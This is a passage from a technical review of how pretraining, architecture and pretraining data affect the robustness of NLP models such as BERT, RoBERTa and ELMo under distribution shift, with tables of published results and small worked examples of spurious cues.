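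TriviaQA allows one more controlled test, because it pairs the same questions with different documents. On Google snippets, BERT gets 48.4% right when trained on Wikipedia pages and 60.7% when trained on snippets. On Wikipedia pages, it gets 43.3% when trained on snippets and 50.1% when trained on Wikipedia pages. Changing only the documents lowers BERT's accuracy by 7 to 12 points, a much smaller drop than under many of the shifts that also change the questions.

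The wording of the questions can matter even more. WikiHop's questions are pairs of a name and a relation, such as a person and "place of birth", rather than sentences. After training on any other single dataset, BERT scored at most 12.6% on them and DocQA at most 9.2%. With up to 15,000 WikiHop examples added to the training data, BERT reached 50.5% and DocQA 42.0%, so both models could evidently do the task once they had learned the format.

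### Good scores for the wrong reasons

A model can score well on an unfamiliar dataset by using a shortcut instead of reading the passage as intended. In SQuAD, for example, choosing a phrase near words from the question often gives the right answer. A model that relies on this shortcut will also score well on a new dataset where it works.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined how well OOD tests reveal such habits in ten pretrained models fine-tuned on SQuAD. For each of five known shortcuts, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by the relative fall in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then compared the models' ranking by shortcut reliance with their ranking on five other datasets.

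Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, and is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Between the models' rankings by accuracy and by shortcut reliance, τ was above 0.8 for TriviaQA and 0.75 for NewsQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries. It was 0.70 for ordinary SQuAD accuracy, so a model's score on Natural Questions would have been a worse guide to its shortcut reliance than its SQuAD score, which requires no OOD test. T5 Large came first on Natural Questions, yet its accuracy fell by an average of 4.7% when a shortcut didn't work, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA Large, another pretrained transformer.

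The smaller differences between datasets are less certain because ten models form only 45 pairs. A τ of 0.81 instead of 0.70 means that two or three more pairs are in the same order. The study also covers only shortcuts that researchers had already identified.

The datasets share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa Large on TriviaQA or SearchQA instead of SQuAD, its reliance on the SQuAD shortcuts rose from about 3% to 15 or 16%. TriviaQA was the best dataset for detecting shortcuts but one of the worst for training a model to avoid them.

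BERT Base was the least accurate of the ten models on SQuAD and relied on shortcuts the most, with its performance falling by 7.2% on average. An older recurrent system might rely on them even more, but the study didn't include any models trained from scratch.

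## Does the gain come from the transformer architecture or from pretraining?

Pretraining probably accounts for most of the gain, but the evidence under natural shift is limited. When test and training data come from the same distribution, pretraining greatly improves both transformers and ConvNets, and a transformer without it often does worse than older models. Under shift, the closest thing to a controlled test is on grammatical parsing rather than text classification.

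Hendrycks and colleagues can't separate the effect of the transformer architecture from the effect of pretraining because their comparison changes both at once. The table sorts their models by architecture and by whether the encoder was pretrained.

| | Encoder not pretrained | Encoder pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Older architecture | Bag of words, word averages, LSTMs, ConvNets, DocQA | None |
| Transformer | None | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT |

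Let S be a model's score, with T for transformer, O for older architecture, P for pretrained and N for not pretrained. The 2020 study measures S(T,P) − S(O,N), which splits in two ways:

S(T,P) − S(O,N) = [S(T,P) − S(T,N)] + [S(T,N) − S(O,N)]

S(T,P) − S(O,N) = [S(O,P) − S(O,N)] + [S(T,P) − S(O,P)]

In each line, the first bracket is the effect of pretraining and the second is the effect of architecture. Both lines need a score from an empty cell. They can also divide the gain differently, for example if transformers beat ConvNets only when both are pretrained.

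### All four cells without a shift

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, measured the in-distribution accuracy of a transformer and three types of ConvNet, each with about 230 million parameters. They trained each model on the labelled data twice, once from random weights and once after pretraining it to fill in hidden stretches of web text. Every model had the same pretraining corpus, objective and number of pretraining steps. The ConvNets had no self-attention, but they kept the attention that connects a model's input side to its output side.

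| Model | SST-2, not pretrained | SST-2, pretrained | IMDb, not pretrained | IMDb, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 78.44 | 92.09 | 84.81 | 94.16 |
| Lightweight ConvNet | 81.65 | 92.20 | 85.88 | 93.60 |
| Dilated ConvNet | 79.01 | 92.09 | 85.84 | 93.92 |
| Dynamic ConvNet | 82.80 | 91.59 | 85.69 | 93.35 |

On SST-2, the pretrained transformer beats the lightweight ConvNet trained from scratch by 10.44 points. Pretraining accounts for the whole lead under both formulas. The first attributes 13.65 points to pretraining and −3.21 to architecture, and the second attributes 10.55 and −0.11.

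Architecture mattered more when the model had to compare two texts. The pretrained ConvNets scored about 75% on MNLI, compared with 84% for the transformer, and about 70 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 90. Tay and colleagues attribute the gap to the ConvNets' lack of attention between the two texts. Adding a single layer of such attention raised their MNLI accuracy to about 83%.

Tay and colleagues tested distribution shift only with COGS, a synthetic test in which a model translates sentences with new combinations of familiar elements into logical formulas. The transformer scored 77.5% and the ConvNets 76.9%, but Tay and colleagues don't specify whether these models were pretrained.

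On harder tasks, a transformer without pretraining can fail almost completely. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019) trained a network with BERT's architecture from random weights. It reached 14.9 F1 on SQuAD, compared with 86.5 for pretrained BERT, and 66.3% on MNLI. The older BiDAF scores 77.2 on SQuAD without a pretrained encoder, and ESIM scores about 72% on MNLI. Both older models start from static word vectors, which the random transformer did not have, so their lead isn't due only to architecture. Still, the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce BERT's in-distribution scores.

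### Pretraining on the task's own text

Standard pretraining teaches a model to predict missing words in a large amount of outside text. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) separated the effect of predicting missing words from the effect of the outside text. They pretrained a transformer on the task's own training texts without labels, then fine-tuned it on the same texts with labels. This "self-pretraining" uses no outside text, so any gain must come from predicting missing words.

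The table gives results for ELECTRA-small, a transformer with 14 million parameters. The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD, which uses F1. Standard pretraining used books and Wikipedia.

| Dataset | No pretraining | Task's own text | Same amount of Wikipedia text | Standard pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.86 | 96.27 | 95.82 | 96.13 |
| Quora paraphrase | 82.93 | 90.66 | 89.16 | 90.34 |
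| MNLI | 65.49 | 78.39 | 78.64 | 82.29 |
| SQuAD | 15.82 | 63.01 | – | 75.96 |

Krishna and colleagues measure the gain from self-pretraining as a percentage of the gain from standard pretraining. It averaged 104% over ten classification datasets, but was 77% on MNLI and 78% on SQuAD. For RoBERTa Base, a larger model, it was 88% on MNLI and 78% on SQuAD. Self-pretraining therefore provides most of the in-distribution gain even where outside text helps.

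We can't tell from these results how self-pretrained models would do under natural shift. Krishna and colleagues report "out-of-distribution" results, but for these they pretrained on one dataset, then fine-tuned and tested on another, so there was no shift between the labelled training data and the test data.

The self-pretrained and standard models could also lose different amounts of accuracy under distribution shift, even if they have equal in-distribution accuracy, because they make different mistakes. On Quora, their accuracies are within half a point of each other, but exactly one of them is right on 8.9% of the questions. For two separately fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model, the figure is about 5%.

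*Never Train from Scratch* (Amos, Berant and Gupta, 2023) applied self-pretraining to both the transformer and S4, a newer alternative. S4 is a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text as an LSTM does but updates it with a linear rule. On IMDb reviews read one character at a time, the transformer scored 79.08% and S4 86.82% without pretraining. After self-pretraining, they scored 91.02% and 90.34%. Self-pretraining thus closed a gap of almost 8 points between the architectures without any outside text. The paper also found significant gains when both kinds of training used the same amount of computation, so longer training doesn't explain the result. This comparison is also in-distribution.

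### Pretrained LSTMs under shift

ELMo is a pretrained LSTM, so it provides some evidence of how an older architecture performs with pretraining. The gap between ELMo and BERT depends heavily on the task.

Agarwal and Nenkova measured how much performance models lose on Amazon reviews when their training data is outdated. Switching from an LSTM with GloVe vectors to BERT reduced this loss. Keeping the LSTM and adding ELMo, which is itself a pretrained LSTM, achieved about four fifths of that reduction. This suggests that pretraining matters much more than architecture for this shift.

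Adding ELMo to ESIM produced less than a fifth of BERT's improvement on the shifts between SNLI and MNLI. Even this gain is uncertain, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used different software for the two versions of ESIM.

*An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) also found little benefit from ELMo. Adding ELMo to InferSent, an LSTM model trained on MNLI, raised the MNLI score from 70.5 to 72.5 but lowered the score on the science questions in SciTail from 24.7 to 18.5. Both SciTail scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the three MNLI labels may have been converted to two incorrectly.

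On question answering, the pretrained LSTM performs about as well as the pretrained transformer under distribution shift. Yogatama and colleagues trained BERT Base (the transformer) and a BiDAF reader with ELMo (the LSTM) on SQuAD, then tested them on four other datasets. The two pretrained networks are similar in size, with 110 million and almost 100 million parameters. The four datasets include QuAC, which contains questions from a dialogue about a Wikipedia article, QA-SRL, which asks who did what in a sentence, and QA-ZRE, which asks for facts such as a person's place of birth. The scores are F1.

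| Model | SQuAD | TriviaQA | QuAC | QA-SRL | QA-ZRE | Average of the four new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 86.5 | 35.6 | 56.2 | 77.5 | 55.3 | 56.2 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 81.8 | 32.9 | 45.0 | 68.7 | 60.2 | 51.7 |

BERT scores 4.7 points higher than the other model on SQuAD and an average of 4.5 points higher on the other datasets, so both models' scores drop by almost the same amount from SQuAD to the other datasets, about 30 points on average.

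Yogatama and colleagues also trained both models on a mixture of tasks that included all five datasets. Comparing the scores above with the mixture-trained scores gives a rough target drop, which averages 20 points for BERT and 15 for ELMo. This probably understates ELMo's drop more than BERT's. Training on the mixture lowered ELMo's SQuAD score by 3.5 points and BERT's by only 1.1, so ELMo's attainable scores are likely to be further above its mixture-trained scores than BERT's are.

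These comparisons don't isolate the effect of architecture, even where the models are similar in size. BERT and ELMo were pretrained on different tasks. ELMo also supplies word vectors to a separate model trained on the labelled data, whereas fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT. BERT's large lead on natural language inference could come from the architecture or from either of these other differences.

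### A transformer without pretraining under shift

The remaining cell has a natural-shift test in parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019) trained parsers on Wall Street Journal sentences and tested them on the Brown corpus (varied American prose), Genia (biomedical text) and the English Web Treebank.

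The In-Order parser processes the sentence with an LSTM, while the Chart parser uses self-attention, the core of the transformer. Fried and colleagues trained both without outside text, then built versions that use pretrained BERT as the encoder. The scores are F1 for the phrases each parser identifies, averaged over five training runs. The average source drops were calculated for this report.

| Parser | Wall Street Journal | Brown | Genia | Web | Average source drop |
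|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Order (LSTM) | 91.5 | 85.6 | 80.3 | 79.1 | 9.8 |
| In-Order with static word vectors | 92.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 9.2 |
| Chart (self-attention) | 93.3 | 88.0 | 82.7 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| In-Order with BERT | 95.7 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 5.5 |
| Chart with BERT | 95.6 | 93.1 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 5.9 |

Replacing the LSTM parser with the self-attention parser reduces the average drop by less than a point, while adding BERT to the self-attention parser reduces it by 3 points. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than architecture here, although BERT also makes the parser much larger.

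However, BERT's relative benefit is not consistently larger under shift. Adding BERT removes 35% of the self-attention parser's errors on the Wall Street Journal and between 28% and 42% on the other texts. The smallest reduction is on Genia, perhaps because biomedical text is unlike the books and Wikipedia articles BERT was pretrained on. Fried and colleagues conclude that pretraining improves parsing generally, with no special benefit for unfamiliar text.

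The advantage of self-attention shrinks under shift. Chart, the self-attention parser, makes 21% fewer errors than In-Order, the LSTM parser, on the Wall Street Journal, but only 12% to 17% fewer elsewhere. Part of this change may come from how the parsers build their answers. In-Order takes account of the structure it has already built, while Chart scores each phrase separately. When both use BERT, In-Order is slightly ahead on all three unfamiliar sources, so Chart's method may partly offset an advantage of self-attention under shift.

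The parsing study has no pretrained LSTM encoder, so it covers only three of the four combinations of architecture and pretraining. The relative contributions of pretraining and architecture could also be different for classification, because a parser makes many linked decisions about each sentence, whereas a classifier makes one.

In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) compared a randomly initialised transformer with BERT and RoBERTa networks of the same structure. They made tiny changes to the input vectors, chosen to disturb the network, and measured how far its last-layer vectors moved. BERT was more stable than the random network, and RoBERTa was more stable than BERT. They suggest that this stability explains the 2020 results. But they did not measure the random network's accuracy on shifted text, and they acknowledge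 that their theory gives no useful guarantee when the new text is far from the training data.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these experiments compares transformers with other architectures, each with and without pretraining, on text classification under natural shift. Awadalla and colleagues found that encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder models are equally robust after fine-tuning on SQuAD, but those models were all pretrained transformers, so the finding doesn't fill this gap.

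A clean experiment would train a transformer, an LSTM or state-space model, and a ConvNet of equal size in three ways: from random weights, after pretraining on the task's own text, and after pretraining on a large outside corpus. Every architecture would use the same pretraining data, objective and tokenizer. For tasks with two input texts, every model would also need some attention between the texts, or the ConvNet's known weakness on MNLI would distort the result.

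Each model would then be fine-tuned on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, and vice versa, and likewise for SNLI and MNLI. Training every model on both datasets in a pair would give target drops as well as source drops. Each model would need several runs, because the two LSTMs that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2 differed by 16 points.

The self-pretrained models would help show whether any benefit of pretraining comes from the word-prediction training itself or from the outside text. A model pretrained only on short film reviews has been trained to predict words but has seen little of the vocabulary of long reviews. If it held up as well on IMDb as a model pretrained on the web, the word-prediction training would be enough to explain the robustness. If it did much worse, the benefit would come from the web text.

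If a transformer trained from random weights scores only 15 F1 on SQuAD, its score can't fall much further under distribution shift, so a small drop wouldn't show that it is robust. The experiment should therefore start with sentiment analysis, where these transformers reach usable accuracy, and compare models with similar in-distribution scores where possible.

Part of this experiment would take little compute, because Tay and colleagues have released their pretrained ConvNets and transformers. They fine-tuned both kinds on SST-2 and IMDb. Repeating that fine-tuning, then testing the SST-2 models on IMDb and the IMDb models on SST-2, would show whether a pretrained ConvNet keeps its accuracy as well as a pretrained transformer does.

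## What do the amount and variety of pretraining data contribute, and why would they help?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that larger and more varied pretraining data makes a model more robust, because RoBERTa loses less performance than BERT Large under several shifts. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the data accounts for a small part of RoBERTa's lead on familiar text. Other experiments suggest that what a model learns from its text matters more than the number of words, and that pretraining helps more with unfamiliar wording than with misleading patterns in the labelled data.

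### RoBERTa and BERT Large

The table gives each model's average drop in the 2020 study, in points, calculated from the published scores for all directions of each shift.

| Shift | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb film reviews | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Yelp cuisines | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ReCoRD, CNN and Daily Mail | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| STS-B, two caption sources | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| STS-B, two news sources | 17.3 | 9.4 |

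RoBERTa does better on four of the five shifts, though the smaller differences could be due to chance because each model has only one score. Hendrycks and colleagues call the larger pretraining corpus one of the largest differences between the models, but the paper that introduced RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) lists several other differences.

| | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 16 GB of books and Wikipedia | 160 GB, adding news, web pages and stories |
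| Training steps | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Passages per step | 256 | About 8,000 |
| Choice of hidden words | Fixed in advance, with ten versions of each passage | New each time |
| Judging whether one passage follows another | Yes | No |
| Passage length | Shorter for the first 90% of steps | Full length throughout |
| Vocabulary | 30,000 word pieces | 50,000 word pieces |

RoBERTa trains for half as many steps as BERT but processes about 16 times as many passages, counting repeats. Liu and colleagues introduced the changes in stages, so their results show how much each stage added. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other two datasets.

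| Version | SQuAD | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 90.9 | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa method on BERT's 16 GB, 100,000 steps | 93.6 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| The same with 160 GB | 94.0 | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| 160 GB, 300,000 steps | 94.4 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| 160 GB, 500,000 steps | 94.6 | 90.2 | 96.4 |

Training on ten times as much text adds only 0.3 to 0.4 points, about a tenth of RoBERTa's total lead over BERT. The new training method accounts for 59 to 73% of that lead without any new kind of text, although it also processes about three times as many passages as BERT's did.

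This may understate the value of the extra data. The gains from longer training could depend on having plenty of text, and Liu and colleagues did not report a 500,000-step run on the small corpus. They also acknowledge that their larger corpus is more varied, so the effects of size and variety can't be separated.

More importantly, all these scores are in-distribution. To test the robustness claim, someone would need to fine-tune the two 100,000-step versions, one pretrained on 16 GB and one on 160 GB, and compare their losses on shifted text.

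### Experiments that change the corpus

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared RoBERTa models pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The text came from Wikipedia and self-published books in roughly constant proportions, so these models differ much more in the amount of text than in its variety. The paper also included the standard RoBERTa Base, pretrained on about 30 billion words.

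The models needed relatively little text to learn grammar. In one test, they had to give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, such as the one with correct verb agreement. After training on 100 million words, they were within 9 points of human accuracy, and more text added only 6 points.

Language-understanding tasks required much more pretraining data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark, including yes-or-no questions about a passage and small inference datasets. On most of these, scores rose fastest after the first billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the later gains come from commonsense knowledge and other skills beyond grammar.

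Here too, the models differ in more than the amount of pretraining text. Those pretrained on little text were smaller, to prevent overfitting, and RoBERTa Base's corpus also contains news and web pages. The tests again involved no shift between labelled training data and test data.

To test variety, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, pretrained French models on samples chosen either at random or for a varied vocabulary. They measured variety by entropy,

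H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of the sample made up by word i. Entropy is high when a sample contains many different words in fairly even proportions. Paired samples were similar in size, and every model had the same compute budget.

Both kinds of sampling could cut the pretraining data by up to 94% while maintaining performance after fine-tuning. Variety helped more when the researchers trained only the final classification layer, with the varied sample scoring up to 10 points higher on some tasks. This suggests that variety can improve what a model learns in pretraining, but that full fine-tuning removes much of the difference.

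In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a natural shift. They pretrained models with RoBERTa's architecture on standard Basque (1.22 billion words, largely news and web text), on social media and historical texts (about 210 million words), or on both. For the inference task, they fine-tuned the models on 392,000 machine-translated pairs in standard Basque and tested them on 894 pairs that earlier researchers adapted into three dialects.

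Adding the non-standard text improved results on dialect, social media and historical text without reducing scores on standard Basque. It helped more when labelled data was scarce. But the combined corpus is about 17% bigger than the standard one and includes the kinds of language used in the tests, so the gain could come from having seen dialect rather than from variety in general. Most of the other non-standard tasks also used similar text for fine-tuning and testing.

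*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) finds the same difficulty in earlier work on small language models, where the corpus typically changes along with the amount of training, the way words are split or the evaluation.

### Why GloVe's 840 billion tokens were not enough

The amount of pretraining data can't be the whole explanation for robustness, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, because GloVe vectors were trained on far more text than BERT. Models that use GloVe vectors are nevertheless not very robust. GloVe's corpus had about 840 billion tokens and BERT's about 3 billion. Even counting all of its roughly 40 passes over that corpus, BERT processed well under a quarter of GloVe's total.

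A small example shows what GloVe's text can and can't do. Suppose the labelled reviews contain "excellent" and "dreadful" but never "superb". A bag-of-words classifier using logistic regression adjusts the weight of word j in proportion to

Σ_i (y_i − p_i) x_ij,

where y_i is the label of review i (1 for positive, 0 for negative), p_i is the predicted probability of a positive label, and x_ij is the number of times the word occurs. Since "superb" never occurs, this sum is always zero. Its weight stays at its starting value of 0, and a review consisting only of "superb" gets a probability of 0.5, assuming b is 0.

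Pretraining gives each word a vector, here with two invented numbers: (0.9, 0.2) for "excellent", (−0.9, 0.2) for "dreadful" and (0.8, 0.3) for "superb". The second number is the same for both training words, so the classifier learns to use only the first. With weights of 3 and 0, "excellent" gets a probability of 0.94 and "superb" gets 0.92. "Superb" never appears in the labelled data, but the classifier can apply what it learned from "excellent".

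Static vectors such as GloVe can provide this benefit, although they sometimes put opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together. BERT's larger advantage must therefore come from something else, most likely context. With GloVe, the encoder has to learn from labelled examples how "far from superb" differs from "a superb film", whereas BERT learns to combine words during pretraining. Storage doesn't explain the advantage, since a GloVe table of 400,000 words takes up about 480 MB and BERT Base about 440 MB.

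In *Contextual Embeddings*, Arora, May and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, GloVe and random vectors, keeping the vectors fixed and training a separate network on top. GloVe trailed BERT by 6.4 points on short film reviews and 12.0 on MNLI. They then divided sentiment and name-recognition examples by number of unseen words, sentence complexity and word ambiguity.

BERT's advantage over GloVe was about the same whether or not a text contained many unseen words, but it was larger for complex or ambiguous language in 11 of 14 comparisons. Although these results are in-distribution, they fit Agarwal and Nenkova's finding that ELMo, which uses context, reduced the drop in performance from outdated training data while GloVe did not.

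### A misleading cue

A good representation solves the problem of "superb" but not every problem. Suppose all the positive reviews in the training data mention a film festival and none of the negative ones do, but on the website where the classifier will be used, mentions of festivals are unrelated to whether a review is positive.

Let s be the sentiment according to the pretrained representation, +1 for positive and −1 for negative, and assume for now that it is always right. Let c be +1 if the review mentions a festival and −1 if it doesn't. The classifier computes

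z = w_s s + w_c c.

In every training review, s and c are equal, so only the sum of the two weights affects the training loss. Weights of 4 and 0 fit the data as well as 0 and 4. If both weights start at zero, training increases them equally, and stopping when they add up to 4 leaves each at 2. A positive review on the new website that doesn't mention a festival then gets z = 2 − 2 = 0, which gives a probability of only 0.5.

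The representation identified the sentiment correctly, but nothing in the labelled data showed that the festival was irrelevant. A more prominent cue makes the problem worse. If c were ±2 instead of ±1, training to the same fit would give weights of 0.8 and 1.6, and the same review would get z = −2.4 and a probability of 0.08. A fake-news classifier can fail this way if it learns to recognise publishers instead of false claims.

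The first of two ways to avoid this problem is to start with a preference for sentiment. If w_s starts at 1 and w_c at 0, training raises them to 2.5 and 1.5, and the festival-free positive review gets a probability of 0.73. Pretraining could supply such a preference, but it would have to favour the right feature for this task.

The second is to include counterexamples. Suppose half the training reviews are positive, the festival cue matches the label 90% of the time, and the representation is right about the sentiment 85% of the time, with independent errors. For a review that seems positive but mentions no festival, the odds of a positive label are

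(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.63,

which is a probability of 0.39. The best classifier for the training source would therefore call the review negative. If better pretraining raises the accuracy of the sentiment reading to 95%, the odds become 2.1 and the probability 0.68. The classifier still uses the festival cue, but the sentiment now outweighs it.

### New inputs and biased training data

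Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, make a similar distinction in general terms. They consider logistic regression on training inputs that vary only in some directions, and treat pretraining as a choice of starting weights. If the training loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the weights

ŵ = w* + P⊥ w_init.

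Here w* depends only on the training data, and P⊥ w_init is the part of the starting weights that lies along directions in which the training data never varies. The starting weights therefore affect predictions only for inputs that differ from the training data in those directions. "Superb" is one such direction for the bag of words, and disagreement between s and c is another when the two always match in training. Once the training data varies enough to determine both weights, the starting weights no longer affect predictions.

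Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift "out-of-support" if it includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the training source, and "in-support" if it only changes how often familiar inputs occur. They predict that pretraining will help with out-of-support shifts but not in-support ones. All their experiments use images, so their evidence about text is only indirect.

One experiment added a colour tint to ImageNet photographs, and half of the training images received a tint specific to their class. At test time, the tint no longer indicated the class. Pretrained models were hardly more robust to this change than their ordinary accuracy predicted. When the test images were instead upside down, an orientation that was not in the fine-tuning data, pretrained models did much better than predicted.

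The pattern also appeared with natural images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a classifier to separate sketches and artistic renditions that resembled ordinary ImageNet photographs from those that did not. On average, 55 pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar-looking images than on the familiar-looking ones. However, the familiar-looking groups contained only 162 sketches and 588 renditions, compared with 50,727 and 29,412 in the unfamiliar-looking groups.

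A third experiment suggests a remedy for biased data. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond, so a model can use gender to predict hair colour. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the full dataset gave little effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on just 64 images, in which each original was paired with a copy that differed only in hair colour, gave high accuracy and high robustness. The model also worked well on men, although all 64 images showed women. Models trained from scratch needed many more such pairs to reach comparable accuracy.

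A developer working with text could try the same approach by collecting a small set of reviews in which the festival cue is equally common in both classes. Pretraining would supply the vocabulary that the set lacks.

### Learning from a few counterexamples

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) examines why pretrained models do better when a shortcut fails. It reports the accuracy of models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, and of models trained on Quora question pairs and tested on PAWS. Shared words are a misleading sign of entailment in HANS and of paraphrase in PAWS.

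| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base, random starting weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 49.1 | 85.3 | 38.9 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |

Pretraining helps a lot on HANS, where BERT's architecture scores at chance without it. But on PAWS, pretrained BERT does worse than the same architecture trained from random weights.

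Tu and colleagues trace the gains on HANS to a few unusual training examples. In 727 MNLI training pairs, about 0.2% of the total, the premise includes every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. To test the importance of these examples, the researchers removed non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those with the most word overlap. With 6.4% of the data removed, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples didn't hurt performance.

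The models also took longer to learn from these unusual examples. Overall accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about five passes through the training data, but accuracy on the high-overlap non-entailment pairs kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training as soon as in-distribution accuracy levels off could miss some of this later improvement.

Quora has only 247 comparable counterexamples for PAWS, and PAWS is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach about 90% on PAWS.

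Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not let models extrapolate to unseen patterns. This seems to contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues, but the two groups mean different things by extrapolation. Tu and colleagues ask whether a model can overcome a shortcut that almost always works in its training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that pretraining may help when counterexamples are rare, because these are almost a new kind of input. In their tint experiment, pretrained models did gain some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had the misleading tint. Both findings are consistent with the festival example, since a better representation helps a model learn more from the same few counterexamples but can't replace them.

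Pretraining can sometimes help even without counterexamples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on artificial sentences where two features each predicted the label perfectly. One was superficial, such as whether the sentence contained "the", and the other was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing". They then tested the models on sentences where the two features disagreed.

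Models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the superficial feature, even though most could learn the grammatical one when it was the only clue. RoBERTa Base, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical feature more often, but still followed the superficial one much of the time. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the grammatical feature. The 1-billion-word model switched when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training sentences were counterexamples. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the 1-million-word model never fully switched.

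In the festival example, this is like starting with a higher weight on sentiment. This result is the best evidence here that more pretraining data can change which feature a model tends to use, although the models trained on larger corpora again also differed in size and in the variety of their data. The features were also simple. Warstadt and colleagues note that RoBERTa still relies on shortcuts in natural language inference, where the right feature combines grammar, word meaning and knowledge of the world.

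Variety in the task's own training data may have a similar effect. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on artificial prompts governed by abstract rules. With 100 different tokens and two rules, models failed when a token's usual role was a perfect but misleading cue, but with a larger vocabulary they learned the rule despite the cue.

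### When the "unseen" text is not new

A pretrained model may do well on a new domain because its pretraining data included unlabelled text from that domain. RoBERTa's corpus includes 63 million English news articles, which Liu and colleagues collected from a web crawl covering September 2016 to February 2019. BERT's contains books and Wikipedia. When RoBERTa is fine-tuned only on CNN articles and tested on Daily Mail articles, both sources are similar to its pretraining data, even if the crawl did not include the exact test articles.

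This may help explain why RoBERTa loses nothing on ReCoRD while BERT Large loses 1.6 points. But if news articles in the corpus were the main reason for RoBERTa's robustness, we would expect it to reduce the drop in sentence similarity more on news than on captions. Its average drop is 46% smaller than BERT Large's on the two news sources and 53% smaller on the two caption sources.

Other work suggests that overlap does matter. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) measures how well a pretraining corpus matches a benchmark using the cross-entropy

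−Σ_w Q(w) log P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are word w, and P(w) is its share in the corpus. The value is high if words that are common in the benchmark are rare in the corpus. On every benchmark tested, a lower value went with higher accuracy for language models used without task-specific examples. In *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* (2025), a small corpus from the same domain as the task usually produced representations about as good as those of BERT, which had much more general text.

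Pretraining text can help even when it comes from outside the test domain. When Krishna and colleagues pretrained a model on one task's text and fine-tuned it on another's, it achieved more than half of the gain from standard pretraining in 88% of cases. The datasets included news, forum posts and tweets, and the benefit did not depend on matching domains. Those results are in-distribution, but ELMo's rising scores on Amazon reviews newer than its pretraining text suggest the same.

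Seeing similar reviews in pretraining helps a classifier that will be used on public restaurant reviews. But if the classifier will be used on confidential medical notes or next year's slang, which its pretraining data is unlikely to include, a test on public text may make it look more robust than it is.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to find for a model pretrained on an enormous corpus. It therefore trains a small model from scratch on simple generated stories without spelling mistakes, then tests it on stories with typing errors. Typing errors are a synthetic shift, but researchers could control the overlap between pretraining and test data in the same way for natural shifts. They could pretrain two models on equal amounts of text, one with restaurant reviews and one without, fine-tune both on film reviews, and compare their accuracy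 on restaurant reviews.

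## Do larger models lose less, and do distilled models lose more?

RoBERTa and BERT Large are about the same size, so size can't explain why RoBERTa loses less. Within one family of models, the larger model usually scores higher on shifted text. Its score often also drops less, but mainly because it makes fewer errors to begin with. Distilled models do worse than their teachers on shifted text, and most of that gap seems to come from their smaller size rather than from distillation.

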